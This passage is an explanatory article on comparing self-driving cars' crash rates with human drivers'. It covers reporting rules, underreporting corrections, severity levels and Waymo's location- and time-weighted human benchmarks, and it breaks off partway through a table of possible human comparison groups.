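# Judging self-driving cars by their crash rate against human drivers, and assigning driving by measured risk

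## Why a driver can be judged by crashes per mile

In a self-driving car, a machine steers, brakes and makes the decisions. Several companies run such cars as taxis in American cities with nobody behind the wheel. Road safety researchers have a standard way to find out whether these cars crash more or less often than people do. They count crashes, divide by the distance driven, and compare the result with the same figure for human drivers.

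Human drivers leave much room for improvement in total deaths, but their death rate per mile is already low. An estimated 36,640 people died in US traffic crashes in 2025, or 1.10 for every 100 million miles of driving, according to *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026) from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. The year before, the figures were 39,254 and 1.19. The newest numbers, in NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities*, show 16,750 deaths and a rate of 1.02 for January to June 2026, against 17,175 and 1.05 a year earlier. A controller only a tenth safer than people would save more than 3,000 lives a year if it did all the driving. But at the 2025 rate, one person dies for about every 91 million miles, and someone who drives 12,000 miles a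 year would need some 7,500 years to cover that distance.

### Who is driving

The *controller* is the person or machine steering, braking and deciding at a given moment, and it can change during a trip. SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts cars into six levels of automation, from 0 (none) to 5 (a machine that can drive anywhere), and three of them matter here.

At Level 2 the car steers and controls its speed, while a person must watch the road throughout and be ready to act. BMW's Motorway Assistant, for example, lets the driver take both hands off the wheel at up to 130 km/h but requires them to keep looking ahead. General Motors and Ford sell similar systems. NHTSA's *Levels of Automation* describes this level as "you drive, you monitor", so the person is still the driver even with their hands off the wheel. A crash rate for such cars measures the person and the machine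 together, so it is of little use for judging either one alone.

A Level 3 car drives itself in certain conditions. The person in the driver's seat may do something else but must take over when asked. BMW introduced a Level 3 system in 2024. Electrive's *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving* (2026) reports that in motorway traffic jams, at up to 60 km/h, the car took full control and the driver could read emails. The system cost €6,000 and worked in few situations, and both BMW and Mercedes withdrew or paused their Level 3 systems in early 2026. General Motors, by contrast, plans to offer an "eyes-off" system on the 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ (Walford, 2026, *Autonomous Hands-Off Driving Coming to GM 1st to 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ*).

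At Level 4, the machine does all the driving within set limits, such as certain cities, roads or weather, and needs no human supervisor. Such a machine is usually called an *automated driving system*, or ADS. An everyday example is a taxi from Waymo, Google's sister company, in which the passenger sits in the back and nobody sits in front. Waymo's cars can ask a remote human agent for information in a confusing situation, but the machine keeps control.

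### Crashes, miles and the rate

A *crash rate* is the number of crashed vehicles, at a stated level of severity, divided by the amount of driving. The severity might be any injury, an airbag deployment, a serious injury or a death. Researchers normally measure the amount of driving, or *exposure*, in vehicle miles. A crash count means little without the exposure, since a fleet that doubles its driving will have more crashes even if it drives somewhat better.

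A fair human benchmark counts crashed vehicles per mile rather than crashes per mile, because an operator of driverless cars counts only its own cars and its own miles. The methodology Waymo publishes with its safety data gives an example. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has had one crash in 100 miles. In 2022 the US had 1.9 police-reported crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, so a fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would look about 70 percent worse if it were compared with the first figure.

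A single crash rate averages over many kinds of driving. A *risk profile* breaks that rate down by road type, hour, weather, and sometimes the kind of driver. For instance, human crash rates are generally higher late at night than during the day, and higher in dense districts than in sparse ones.

### The argument from outcomes

Road safety is meant to keep people from being hurt, and harm per mile measures that directly. If a self-driving car injures more people per mile than the driver it replaced, it matters little that it brakes smoothly, obeys every sign and explains its decisions well.

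The measure can also be applied to a person and a computer program alike. Modern driving software learns much of its behavior from data, and nobody can fully inspect its reasoning. Nobody can inspect a human driver's reasoning either, so licensing authorities give a short test instead, and insurers look at the driving record. *Driverless Cars and Human Error*, an opinion essay in Skeptic, says "The human driver is the control group." It argues that a frightening robotaxi incident proves little without the miles driven and the human rate for the same kind of event.

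Regulators have judged safety devices in this way for a long time. The usual precedent is electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels when a car begins to skid. NHTSA published a first statistical evaluation in 2004, issued a rule in 2007 that made the device compulsory on all new light vehicles from the 2012 model year, and kept updating its estimate of the benefit. Kahane (2014), in *Updated Estimates of Fatality Reduction by Electronic Stability Control*, took car and light-truck models that had gained the device and compared fatal crashes in the last model years without it and the first years with it. Kahane used a control group in place of miles to measure exposure. It consisted of fatal crashes that the device could hardly have prevented, such as those in which another car struck a stationary one. Cars without the device had 353 fatal rollovers and 1,437 control crashes,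 and cars with it had 98 and 986. Rollovers per control crash therefore fell by 60 percent, from about 0.25 to 0.10. Kahane found no significant effect on fatal collisions with pedestrians and cyclists. The analysis relied on crash records and did not require any knowledge of how the device's software worked.

The precedent of stability control supports the method better than it supports any conclusion about driverless cars. Stability control did one narrow task while a human drove, whereas an ADS does all the driving and its maker can change its software.

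A more basic difficulty is that crashes can be counted only after the cars are on the road. Waymo therefore decides whether to release a version using a "safety case", a structured argument backed by test evidence, and later uses the crash record to check that process. A crash count can also miss faults that have not yet hurt anyone. Skeptic recounts that Waymo recalled cars after some of them drove into closed construction zones on freeways, but nobody crashed, so the crash rate would not have shown the fault. Defect investigations and pre-release testing are still necessary, but neither can establish whether fewer people are being hurt over all the miles driven.

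### Four conditions

Comparing drivers by crashes per mile works only if both sides count the same kinds of crash, the driving is comparable, there are enough miles, and past crash rates predict future ones. A hypothetical city shows how the comparison can mislead when these conditions aren't met. Its human drivers cover 100 million miles in a year, and police record 300 crashed vehicles, or 3 per million miles. A driverless fleet covers 2 million miles in the same year and its operator reports 10 crashed vehicles, or 5 per million miles, which makes the fleet look far worse than the human drivers.

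Suppose six of the fleet's ten crashes were scrapes that no human driver would have reported. Without them, the fleet's rate falls to 2 per million miles, which looks a third lower than the human rate. In practice, researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund, reviewed 736 public-road crashes of automated cars and judged only 22 percent serious enough for a police report, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Even death counts depend on the definition. NHTSA counts a death only if it follows within 30 days of a crash on a public road. The National Safety Council (NSC), a nonprofit that uses a broader definition, gives a death rate of 1.12 for the first half of 2026 in *Traffic Fatalities Down Slightly in First Half of 2026*, compared with NHTSA's 1.02.

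Now suppose the fleet keeps to quiet suburban streets. People drive 60 million of their 100 million miles on those streets and crash there 90 times, or 1.5 times per million miles. Their other 210 crashes happen downtown, where the fleet never goes. The fleet's rate of 2 crashes per million miles is a third worse than the human rate on the streets it uses. Real rates also vary by place. NHTSA estimates that deaths per 100 million miles in 2025 ranged from 0.47 in Rhode Island to 1.59 in New Mexico. New Mexicans may not be three times worse at driving, because they drive on different roads. A machine with an average record would look poor beside Rhode Island's drivers and excellent beside New Mexico's.

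The verdict has now reversed twice, and it still rests on four crashes. If the machine were exactly as safe as human drivers on those streets, it would average three crashes in 2 million miles, and it would have four or more by chance about 35 percent of the time. If it were twice as dangerous, it would still have four or fewer about 29 percent of the time. Four crashes are too few to distinguish these cases. Official statistics based on small counts also swing widely. Traffic deaths in the District of Columbia fell from 47 to 25 in 2025, and then NSC reported a rise of 133 percent for the first half of 2026. Neither change is good evidence of how safely people drive in Washington. Estimates of stability control's benefits had the same problem. An earlier NHTSA study credited it with preventing 47 percent of cars' fatal collisions with fixed objects. Kahane thought that figure implausibly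 high and attributed it to too little data; the nearest equivalent in the later study was 31 percent.

If the fleet grows to 100 million miles on the quiet streets with 100 crashed vehicles, its rate is 1 per million miles against 1.5 for human drivers, and chance can no longer explain the gap. But if 80 of those crashes happened in the first 95 million miles and 20 in the last 5 million, after a software update, tomorrow's passenger will ride with software that has a rate of 4 per million miles.

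This last condition conflicts with the need for many miles, because the longest record always includes the oldest software. For most purposes, Waymo pools the driverless miles of all its software releases, arguing that splitting them would weaken the statistics. It notes that recent miles dominate the total because the fleet has grown so fast. This reasonably supports using the average, but it is a weaker argument for the safety of the latest release, for which Waymo relies on its testing. An update can make thousands of cars safer or more dangerous at once. Waymo recalled its software after cars passed stopped school buses, and officials in Austin reported further incidents after an earlier fix. Human drivers also change, though more gradually. The national death rate per 100 million miles was 1.08 in 2014, 1.38 in 2021 and 1.10 in 2025.

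### From judging a driver to choosing one

If we can measure each controller's risk in each driving condition, we can assign the driving to whichever controller is safer in that condition. This goes further than asking whether machines are safer overall, and it can give a better answer than yes or no.

In the invented city, the machine's long-run rate in the suburbs is 1 crashed vehicle per million miles. In this example, trials show that its rate downtown is 8 per million, compared with 5.25 for human drivers. The city has 300 crashed vehicles a year if people drive all 100 million miles, 380 if the machine drives them all, and 270 if the machine drives in the suburbs and people drive downtown.

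A 2024 study in *Nature Communications*, described in Skeptic, suggests that real risk profiles may cross in this way. Cars with advanced systems had lower accident odds than human-driven cars in most matched situations, but higher odds at dawn and dusk and while turning. The study pooled driverless cars with cars that only assist a driver, so it cannot show whether this is true of either kind alone.

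Assigning driving by road type, hour and weather also requires more data than a single comparison, because all four conditions must hold in every category, and each category has only some of the miles or none. Waymo had driven 271 million miles without a human driver by June 2026, with far fewer injury crashes than people in the same areas. But its cities get no appreciable snow, so that record doesn't show how its cars would do on a snowy street. The data on human drivers also has gaps. The mileage figures Waymo uses for people are annual averages that don't separate night from day, and nobody has a reliable count of the miles people drive drunk.

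The figure of 270 crashes in the invented city, and so the saving of 30, also assumes that switching from the car to a human driver never causes a crash. Many trips begin in the suburbs and end downtown, and on each of them someone who has been a passenger must take the wheel as traffic thickens.

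## Counting the same crashes for machines and people

The invented city's fleet had a higher crash rate than human drivers only when its count included scrapes. Real comparisons have the same problem because self-driving cars' crashes enter the public record under a federal order that covers very small contacts, while a human driver's crash usually enters it only if a police officer files a report.

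The difference in which crashes are counted is large enough to reverse the result. Jang (2026) cleaned the federal files for *Where ADS Crashes Differ* and counted 455 crashes of driverless Waymo cars from 2021 to 2024. Waymo's cars drove about 50 million miles without a driver in that period, so they had about 9 crashes per million miles. American drivers had 3.3 police-reported crashed vehicles per million miles in 2022, which makes the Waymo cars look nearly three times as dangerous. But IIHS judged only 64 of Waymo's driverless crashes serious enough for a police report, or 1.3 per million miles.

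### What companies must report

Since 2021, companies that make or operate automated vehicles have had to report crashes to NHTSA under its Standing General Order. NHTSA uses the reports mainly to find safety defects, so the order covers far more crashes than a researcher would want to compare. It defines a crash as any physical impact with a road user or property that causes, or allegedly causes, any damage, injury or death. Companies must report a crash if the automated system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before it, even if the system switched off just before impact. They must also act on press reports, customer complaints and lawsuits, even if they have not verified them. A company that fails to report risks a penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day.

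NHTSA relaxed the rules in June 2025, when its *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) replaced the *Second Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2023).

| Crash of a car with an ADS switched on | Deadline from May 2023 | Deadline from June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Someone dies or goes to hospital | One day, with an update on the tenth day | Five days |
| Pedestrian, cyclist or other person outside a car | One day, for almost any involvement | Five days, if a vehicle strikes the person |
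| An airbag deploys or a vehicle needs a tow | Five days | Five days |
| Any other crash | Monthly, however small the damage | Monthly, but only if there is property damage and (a) it probably exceeds $1,000, (b) no other vehicle was in the crash, or (c) the automated car struck something |

NHTSA gives its reasons in *Supporting Statements Part A* (2026). The one-day deadline forced companies to keep staff available on weekends and holidays, while NHTSA's own follow-up often began several days later. The agency now estimates that reporting takes 19,208 hours a year, down from 31,319, and has asked for approval to collect the reports for three more years.

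The $1,000 test raises the share of reported minor crashes in which the robotaxi hit the other vehicle. Suppose a driver bumps a stationary robotaxi and does $400 of damage. The company had to report that crash in 2024 but no longer does. If the robotaxi had bumped the other car, the company would still have to report it. Any drop in reported minor crashes per mile after June 2025 may therefore come partly from the new rule.

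The change also slightly affects which injuries are reported. Waymo tells readers of its safety data that operators must report every crash with an alleged injury, but the 2025 order doesn't require quite that much. If another car taps a robotaxi, a passenger complains of a sore neck but doesn't go to hospital, and the damage is under $1,000, the company doesn't have to report the crash. Such cases are probably rare, because even a light impact can damage expensive sensors and push the repair bill over $1,000.

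Researchers must also filter the reports before counting crashes. Jang started with 3,773 reports and ended with 2,450 crashes, after removing outdated versions of reports, duplicates from different companies, crashes in parking lots and crashes that happened with the automated system off. Companies also fill in the form differently. Waymo enters "none" as the driver of a driverless car, while Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company, entered a remote operator. A researcher who searches only for "none" gets Waymo's 455 crashes and one from another company. NHTSA says companies have sometimes classified driver assistance as an ADS, or an ADS as driver assistance.

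Some cars reported under the order would not be counted in police data. The order can count a car as part of a crash even if it touched nothing, for example if its braking allegedly made two other cars collide. Police data include only vehicles that made contact, so Waymo leaves such cases out of its comparison. It also leaves out crashes in which its car was in a valid parking space, since police data class a parked car as a fixed object.

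### What the police record

The main source of crash data for human drivers is the police report, and whether an officer writes one depends partly on where the crash happens. *The Economic and Societal Impact of Motor Vehicle Crashes, 2019 (Revised)* (Blincoe, Miller and colleagues, 2023) lists each state's damage threshold, which is $300 in Arizona, $500 in Georgia, $1,000 in California and Texas, and $3,000 in Hawaii and Vermont. Pennsylvania's test is whether a vehicle needs a tow. Waymo operates in the first four states, so a $700 dent can enter the human record in Phoenix but would not in Los Angeles.

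Many drivers also don't report crashes that meet the threshold, often because they fear higher insurance premiums. Self-driving companies have much more to lose by not reporting, and their cars record every impact. Human and self-driving crash records would therefore differ even if the legal thresholds were identical.

Police reports also don't show whether an automated system was on at the time of the crash, according to *A Note on Tesla's Revised Safety Report Crash Rates* (2023). The human benchmark therefore includes an unknown number of crashes in which a car was steering itself while a person supervised.

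### How many human crashes are missing

Blincoe and colleagues, writing for NHTSA, estimated that 53 percent of US crashes in 2019 never entered police records. The share was 59.7 percent for crashes that only damaged property and 31.9 percent for crashes that injured someone. Among injured people, the share missing from police records fell with severity, from 34 percent for minor injuries to 27 percent for moderate injuries and 6 percent for serious ones. Blincoe and colleagues assumed that police records included everyone with a more severe or fatal injury.

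Waymo's page cites this work for the share of damage-only crashes that go unrecorded, but gives it as 60 percent in one place and 69.7 percent in another. The original table lists 6.5 million unrecorded crashes out of 10.9 million, or about 60 percent, so 69.7 is probably a typing error.

All of these estimates are rough. They rest largely on NHTSA's *National Telephone Survey of Reported and Unreported Motor Vehicle Crashes*, completed in 2010, in which drivers had not reported about 30 percent of their crashes to the police. In a similar survey in 1981, the figure was 47 percent. Blincoe and colleagues arrived at a higher total than the 2010 survey because police do not always file a report when a driver calls them, and because insurance records showed many more damaged cars than the survey did.

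The injury figure also depends on an adjustment for other people in the car. The survey collected details only of respondents' own injuries, so Blincoe and colleagues multiplied the unreported injuries by 1.51. Without this adjustment, the unreported share would be about 24 percent instead of 32.

Waymo uses the 32 percent figure to correct its human benchmark for injury crashes, dividing the police-recorded rate by 0.68, the share of crashes that police do record. The corrected benchmark is 3.77 crashed vehicles per million miles, which implies a recorded rate of about 2.56 (3.77 × 0.68). The correction raises the rate by 47 percent rather than 32 because the missing 32 percent is a share of all injury crashes, not of the recorded ones. Waymo's own rate through June 2026 was 0.67, and the table shows how its advantage changes with the assumed share of unrecorded crashes.

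| Share of human injury crashes missing from police records | Human benchmark per million miles | Waymo's reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.56 | 74% |
| 24% | 3.37 | 80% |
| 32% (Waymo's choice) | 3.77 | 82% |
| 50% | 5.13 | 87% |

Even if police recorded every injury crash, the human rate would be nearly four times Waymo's, so correcting for unreported crashes changes the size of the gap but not which rate is lower. For a less safe fleet, the correction could change which rate is lower. A fleet with 3 injury crashes per million miles would have a rate 20 percent lower than human drivers with the correction and 17 percent higher without it.

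Waymo acknowledges that underreporting may differ between cities and that it is hard to put a confidence interval on the national estimate. Its published intervals therefore cover chance variation in the crash counts but not uncertainty in the correction for underreporting.

### Levels of severity

Researchers can compare machines and people at several levels of severity. Each has its own weakness.

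| Level | What counts | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Any property damage | Any contact that causes damage | Companies report nearly all of these and people fewer than half |
| Police-reported | Crashes that police record, or would be expected to | Someone must judge which company reports qualify |
| Any injury | At least one person is hurt, even slightly | The human figure needs a large correction |
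| Airbag deployment | An airbag deploys in any vehicle | Nobody has estimated how many human cases are missing |
| Serious injury or worse | Police code someone as incapacitated or killed | Few events, and rough police codes |

The lowest level is nearly useless for comparison because nobody has a reliable figure for how often people have such minor crashes. In 41 percent of Waymo's reported crashes, the impact changed each vehicle's speed by less than 1 mph, which usually means a dent or a scratch.

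The number of crashes at the police-reported level depends on how a researcher decides which of the crashes in company reports would have been reported to the police. Jang tried several methods on the 828 crashes from 2021 to 2024, including those with a human supervisor in the car. A fixed rule that counted any crash with an evident injury, a tow or an airbag deployment kept 29 percent. A language model that applied a written standard of what a reasonable person would report kept 28 percent, or 36 percent with the doubtful cases. The model also excluded nearly half of the crashes for which the company had named a police agency on the form, almost always because the company's written account did not mention the police.

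Tows were a poor sign of severity. In the full set of 2,450 crashes, Jang found 791 in which only the automated car was towed and 159 in which the other party's vehicle was. Damage alone would not produce that pattern, because the automated car is usually stationary when someone else hits it. Operators tow a car that cannot resume driving itself, even if the damage is slight. When Jang ignored tows of the automated car, the fixed rule kept 14 percent of crashes instead of 29 percent.

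Counting only injury crashes avoids most of these judgments, but empty cars complicate the comparison. A robotaxi on its way to its next passenger has nobody inside to hurt, whereas a human-driven car always has at least a driver. About 52 percent of the driverless crashes in Jang's data involved an empty car. Someone was hurt in 28 percent of the driverless crashes Jang compared and 66 percent of the human ones, but the driverless figure rose to 44 percent when the car had passengers. Empty cars therefore account for about 42 percent of the 38-point gap.

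An empty car spares people injuries, so a city measuring the total effect on its streets can fairly count that benefit. A passenger who wants to know how well the car drives should be more careful with the injury rate, since empty seats lower it regardless of the driving.

Airbags largely avoid this problem because Waymo's deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and because deployment depends on the force of the impact, not on whether someone complains of pain. Waymo doesn't correct the human airbag rate for missing crashes because no one has estimated how many there are. If some are missing, the true human rate is higher than the benchmark, and the comparison understates Waymo's advantage.

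Police are least likely to miss serious injuries, but their injury codes are crude. An officer without medical training puts each person into one of a few categories, sometimes without an examination. Blincoe and colleagues compared older police codes with medical records for pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, and found that 32 percent of those coded as incapacitated had only minor injuries and 31 percent had moderate ones.

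Waymo deals with this by obtaining police reports for its own crashes, so that officers' injury codes are used for both its cars and human drivers. But it requests reports only for crashes it listed as serious or fatal in its own filings. If Waymo lists an injury as moderate and an officer codes the same person as incapacitated, the crash would be missing from Waymo's count, while a similar human crash would be in the benchmark. Waymo also marks cases as "unknown" and leaves them out of the count when it can't get the police report in time. It has so few serious crashes that even a handful of such cases would change its rate noticeably.

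Comparisons are still more reliable for more severe crashes, because fewer human crashes are missing from the data and less depends on someone's decision to report. But severe crashes are also rarer. Waymo's human benchmarks are 3.77 crashes per million miles for any injury, 1.61 for airbag deployment and 0.21 for serious injury, so a fleet needs far more miles to show a difference in serious-injury crashes.

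### Crashed vehicles per mile

The two sides must also use the same unit, crashed vehicles rather than crashes. The police data for 2022 contain 5.93 million crashes and 10.53 million crashed vehicles, or about 1.8 vehicles per crash, so the national rate is 1.9 crashes but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A fleet with 2 crashed vehicles per million miles has a rate about 40 percent lower than that of human drivers, but it looks slightly worse than them if its rate is compared with the 1.9. The mistake is easy to make because official summaries usually list crashes, not vehicles.

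Counting injured people per mile would create a different error. Suppose every car in a city, whether a person or a machine drives it, collides with another car once every 100 miles, and each collision hurts one person. A self-driving fleet of one car would have one injured person per 100 miles. If the fleet grew to include every car, each collision would involve two fleet cars, so the rate would fall to one injured person per 200 miles, even though each car still crashed just as often. This measure also can't be calculated from the federal reports, because companies report only the worst injury in a crash, not the number of people hurt.

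Many press accounts give miles per crash instead of crashes per mile, which makes differences hard to judge. Waymo cites an example from the RAVE checklist, a set of recommended practices for crash-rate comparisons. One machine drives 1 million miles per crash against a human benchmark of 750,000, and another drives 500,000 against a benchmark of 250,000. Both machines drive 250,000 more miles per crash than people do, but the first has 25 percent fewer crashes per mile and the second has 50 percent fewer.

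Averaging miles between crashes also gives the wrong answer. If a fleet drives 10 million miles in an easy district at 2 million miles per crash, and 10 million in a hard one at 500,000, the simple average is 1.25 million miles per crash. The fleet actually had 25 crashes in 20 million miles, or one per 800,000. Crashes per mile average correctly when the distances are equal, and they can be calculated even when there are no crashes. Waymo had no serious-injury crashes in Los Angeles through June 2026, so its rate there is zero, but its miles between crashes would be undefined.

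### Whoever was hurt and whoever was at fault

Waymo's comparison classifies each crash by the worst injury to anyone in it, including pedestrians and people in other cars. If it counted only injuries to Waymo's passengers, a car that protected them while endangering everyone else would look safe.

The comparison also ignores fault, for both driverless cars and human drivers. If researchers removed blameless crashes from only the driverless cars' count, they would make those cars look safer than they are. Ignoring fault can still seem unfair to driverless cars, because Jang's data suggest that other vehicles often hit them from behind. In the more serious rear-end crashes, the driverless car ran into another vehicle about once for every eight times that another vehicle ran into it, while for human drivers the two happen equally often.

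Filtering crashes by fault could also hide bad driving. A car that brakes sharply for no reason will get hit from behind more often, and the driver behind will usually take the blame. Assigning fault from the federal files would also mean relying on accounts written by the operators. Jang told the language model to use the point of contact to work out which vehicle had struck the other. In 26 crashes, the damage recorded on the form showed that the automated car had struck the other vehicle, but the model, which was also given the company's account, identified it as the striking vehicle in only 7 of them.

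## Choosing the human benchmark

Even when the human and self-driving rates count the same types of crashes, the human rate depends on which drivers and miles it includes. According to Understanding AI's *Human drivers are to blame for most serious Waymo collisions*, the human baseline is harder to get right than Waymo's own crash rate because Waymo's sensors record its cars' crashes.

### Easy miles and hard miles

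Suppose a machine has 1.2 crashed vehicles per million miles on easy roads and 6 per million on hard ones. Human drivers have 1 and 5, so the machine is 20 percent worse on both kinds of road. But the machine does 95 percent of its driving on easy roads, while people do only half of theirs there. The overall rates are:

- Machine: 0.95 × 1.2 + 0.05 × 6 = 1.44
- People: 0.50 × 1 + 0.50 × 5 = 3.00

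The machine's overall rate is 52 percent lower than the human rate, even though replacing a human driver with the machine would raise the risk on every road. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. Weighting the human rates by the machine's mix of roads removes it. The human rate is then 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 5 = 1.20, and the comparison correctly puts the machine's rate of 1.44 at 20 percent higher.

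The same mistake can make a safer machine look more dangerous. If a machine's crash rate is 20 percent lower than people's on both kinds of road but it does 90 percent of its driving on hard ones, its overall rate is 3.68, which is 23 percent higher than the human rate of 3.00. This version of the error also matters for robotaxis, which tend to work in the busy parts of cities.

A national average mixes even more kinds of driving. On roads other than freeways, drivers in Memphis are involved in fatal crashes 8.4 times as often per mile as drivers in Boston, according to Waymo's *Not All Miles are Equal* (2026). The national average overstates the risk in Boston about threefold and understates it in Memphis by the same factor.

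The error can also change direction with crash severity. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, in *High-resolution urban fatal crash rate benchmarks for automated driving system assessment*, found that the 50 largest urban areas generally had lower fatal crash rates than the country as a whole, which suggests that small towns and rural areas have higher ones. Minor crashes show the opposite pattern in at least some cities. San Francisco's surface streets had 5.86 police-reported crashed vehicles per million miles in 2022, against 3.3 nationally on all roads. A national benchmark would therefore tend to make a city fleet look too safe on fatal crashes and could make it look too dangerous on minor ones.

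### Matching place, road, vehicle and year

Waymo's published comparison uses human benchmarks from *Benchmarks for Retrospective Automated Driving System Crash Rate Analysis* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2023). All six researchers worked for Waymo, but they used only public data. They narrowed the data on human drivers in four steps.

The researchers began with the counties where driverless taxis operated: Maricopa County (Phoenix), San Francisco and Los Angeles. Arizona and California keep police crash records and mileage estimates that researchers can break down by county.

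Next they removed freeways from both the crashes and the miles, because the commercial driverless services did not use them at the time. Surface streets have 2.3 times the fatal crash rate of freeways, so a human benchmark that included freeways would have been too low for a fleet that drove only on surface streets. Fleets that do use freeways need a freeway benchmark too, which Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues have since built in *From Stoplights to On-Ramps*.

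The third step was to keep only passenger vehicles (cars, light trucks and vans) and drop motorcycles and heavy trucks. The county mileage tables don't break down miles by vehicle type, so Scanlon and colleagues used federal tables to find the share of each state's urban miles driven by passenger vehicles, then applied that share to the county totals.

Finally, they took crashes and miles from 2022, the latest year with complete data in every source. But Waymo has driven most of its miles since then, and the national death rate per mile fell by about a fifth between 2021 and 2025. If injury crashes have become rarer too, a 2022 benchmark is somewhat too high for miles driven in 2026 and makes Waymo look slightly better than it should.

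### Reweighting by small areas

A county still contains both easy and hard streets, and a taxi fleet doesn't spread its driving across them as residents do. Chen, Scanlon and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Benchmarks*, dealt with this by dividing each county into map cells of about 1.27 square kilometers, or half a square mile. They then calculated:

Benchmark = (w₁ × c₁/m₁ + w₂ × c₂/m₂ + …) ÷ (w₁ + w₂ + …)

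For each cell, *c* is the number of crashed vehicles with human drivers, *m* is the number of miles people drive there, and *w* is the number of miles Waymo drives there. The formula averages the human crash rates, *c/m*, weighting each cell in proportion to Waymo's miles. The result is the crash rate people would have if they drove where Waymo drives. Applied to the easy and hard roads in the invented example, the formula gives 1.20.

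Chen and colleagues applied the formula to 21.9 million driverless miles through June 2024. The table shows the factor by which the formula multiplied the human crash rate.

| Crashes counted | San Francisco | Phoenix | Los Angeles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police-reported | 1.38 | 1.14 | 1.21 |
| Any injury | 1.38 | 1.19 | 1.34 |
| Airbag deployment | 1.32 | 1.12 | 1.24 |
| Serious injury or worse | 1.47 | 1.20 | 0.99 |
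| Death | 1.10 | 1.16 | 0.93 |

Most of the factors are above 1 because Waymo did more of its driving in dense commercial districts than people did, and human drivers crash more often there. There were too few deaths for any of the three factors to differ clearly from 1.

The factor depends on where the fleet drives. Most of Waymo's first 100,000 driverless miles in San Francisco were in the Sunset, a district with relatively few crashes, and the factor was below 1. It rose as the service spread to the northeast of the city. In Arizona, an early fleet of minivans that served only the suburb of Chandler had a factor of 1.01 for police-reported crashes. The later fleet, which also served downtown Phoenix, had a factor of 1.14.

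A factor of 1.38 can change whether a mediocre fleet appears safer than human drivers. A fleet with a crash rate 20 percent above the unweighted human rate is 13 percent below the reweighted one. The effect is much smaller for Waymo, whose injury crash rate in San Francisco through June 2026 was 90 percent below the reweighted benchmark. If the 2024 factor still holds, Waymo's rate would be about 86 percent below the unweighted benchmark.

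Chen and colleagues all worked for Waymo too, and their method mostly raises the human crash rate that Waymo is compared with. But Waymo publishes its miles by area, so outsiders can repeat the calculation. The main weakness is that one cell can contain both a busy main road and quiet side streets, and the formula doesn't correct for any difference in how Waymo and human drivers split their miles between them. Smaller cells would help, but police often record crash locations imprecisely, and the road-level traffic data leave out many local streets.

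Waymo's overall benchmark of 3.77 injury crashes per million miles is weighted the same way. It averages five city benchmarks, which range from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco, by Waymo's miles in each city. San Francisco accounts for 30 percent of the miles but 54 percent of the crashes expected of human drivers. If Waymo grew faster in Phoenix than elsewhere, the overall benchmark would fall even if human driving did not change.

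Researchers can also use human drivers from a much wider area as the benchmark. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), the IIHS review of company crash reports, compared Waymo with human drivers across whole urbanized areas, because the federal government publishes mileage for those areas each year. The San Francisco area includes Oakland and other cities, although Waymo's driverless cars stayed mostly within the city of San Francisco. In that area, Waymo had 1.56 crashes per million miles that were, or may have been, serious enough for a police report.

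| Human benchmark for San Francisco | Police-reported crashes per million miles | Waymo's reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Whole urbanized area | 2.40 | 35% |
| San Francisco County | 5.86 | 73% |
| San Francisco County, reweighted by cell | 8.08 | 81% |

The human figures also cover different years and vehicle types, but the area is probably the main reason for the gap. Waymo's crash rate is lower than all three. A fleet with 4 crashes per million miles would look much worse than human drivers on the first benchmark and much better on the other two.

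Human mileage figures can also be unreliable. Between 2023 and 2024, the number of police-reported crashes in the Phoenix area barely changed, but the official mileage estimate fell by 18 percent, so the calculated human crash rate rose by 22 percent. Teoh and colleagues suspect a data error or a change in the state's reporting. Their overall conclusions did not depend on it.

### Time of day and weather

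Police reports give the hour and weather of each crash, but the annual mileage averages don't show when or in what weather people drove those miles, so Waymo's main safety page adjusts for place but not for time of day.

Chen and colleagues tested how much time of day affects the human benchmark in San Francisco, using the county transportation authority's 2016 estimates of traffic by time of day. Waymo drove 40.5 percent of its miles between 6:30 p.m. and 3 a.m., compared with 24.1 percent for traffic in general. Reweighting the human crash rate to match Waymo's hours alone raised it by 5 percent for injury crashes and 16 percent for airbag deployments.

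*Do time of day and day of week matter*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, uses newer data to adjust the human benchmark more fully. It combines 2023 crash and mileage records from four counties with detailed traffic data from the company Inrix. Between midnight and 4 a.m., human crash rates were 2 to 4.8 times the average on weekdays and 2.7 to 6.2 times on weekends. If people had driven at the same places and times as Waymo, their crash rates would have been 41 to 71 percent higher. Over 127 million miles through September 2025, Waymo's injury crash rate was 82 percent below this adjusted benchmark.

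People drive only 1.5 percent of their miles between midnight and 4 a.m., while Waymo's overnight share is about four times as large. Waymo estimates that people driving in the same places and at the same times would have had 359 more injury crashes than its cars did, 189 of them between 8 p.m. and 4 a.m. A benchmark that ignores the time of day therefore probably understates the human risk on Waymo's miles, which makes Waymo look less safe by comparison.

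The human benchmark can't be adjusted for weather in the same way. Waymo's cars stop operating when fog, rain or blowing sand gets too heavy, but some people keep driving. Their crashes stay in the benchmark because nobody has the mileage data needed to exclude those conditions. This probably favors Waymo's cars. The effect should be small in the cities Chen and colleagues studied, where such weather is uncommon, but it could be larger in a city with long winters.

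### Which human drivers

Comparing crash rates at the same hour makes the choice of human drivers more important, because some of the extra risk at 2 a.m. comes from people who are drunk or tired. A researcher could compare the self-driving car with at least four groups of drivers.

| Human benchmark | What the comparison would show | Available data |
|---|---|---|
| All drivers in the area | Whether the machine crashes less than the current mix of drivers | Public police and mileage records |
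| Sober, attentive drivers | Whether it is safer than a person driving well | No count of the miles people drive in this state |
| Drivers of the newest cars | Whether it is safer than a person with up-to-date safety equipment | Insurance claims |
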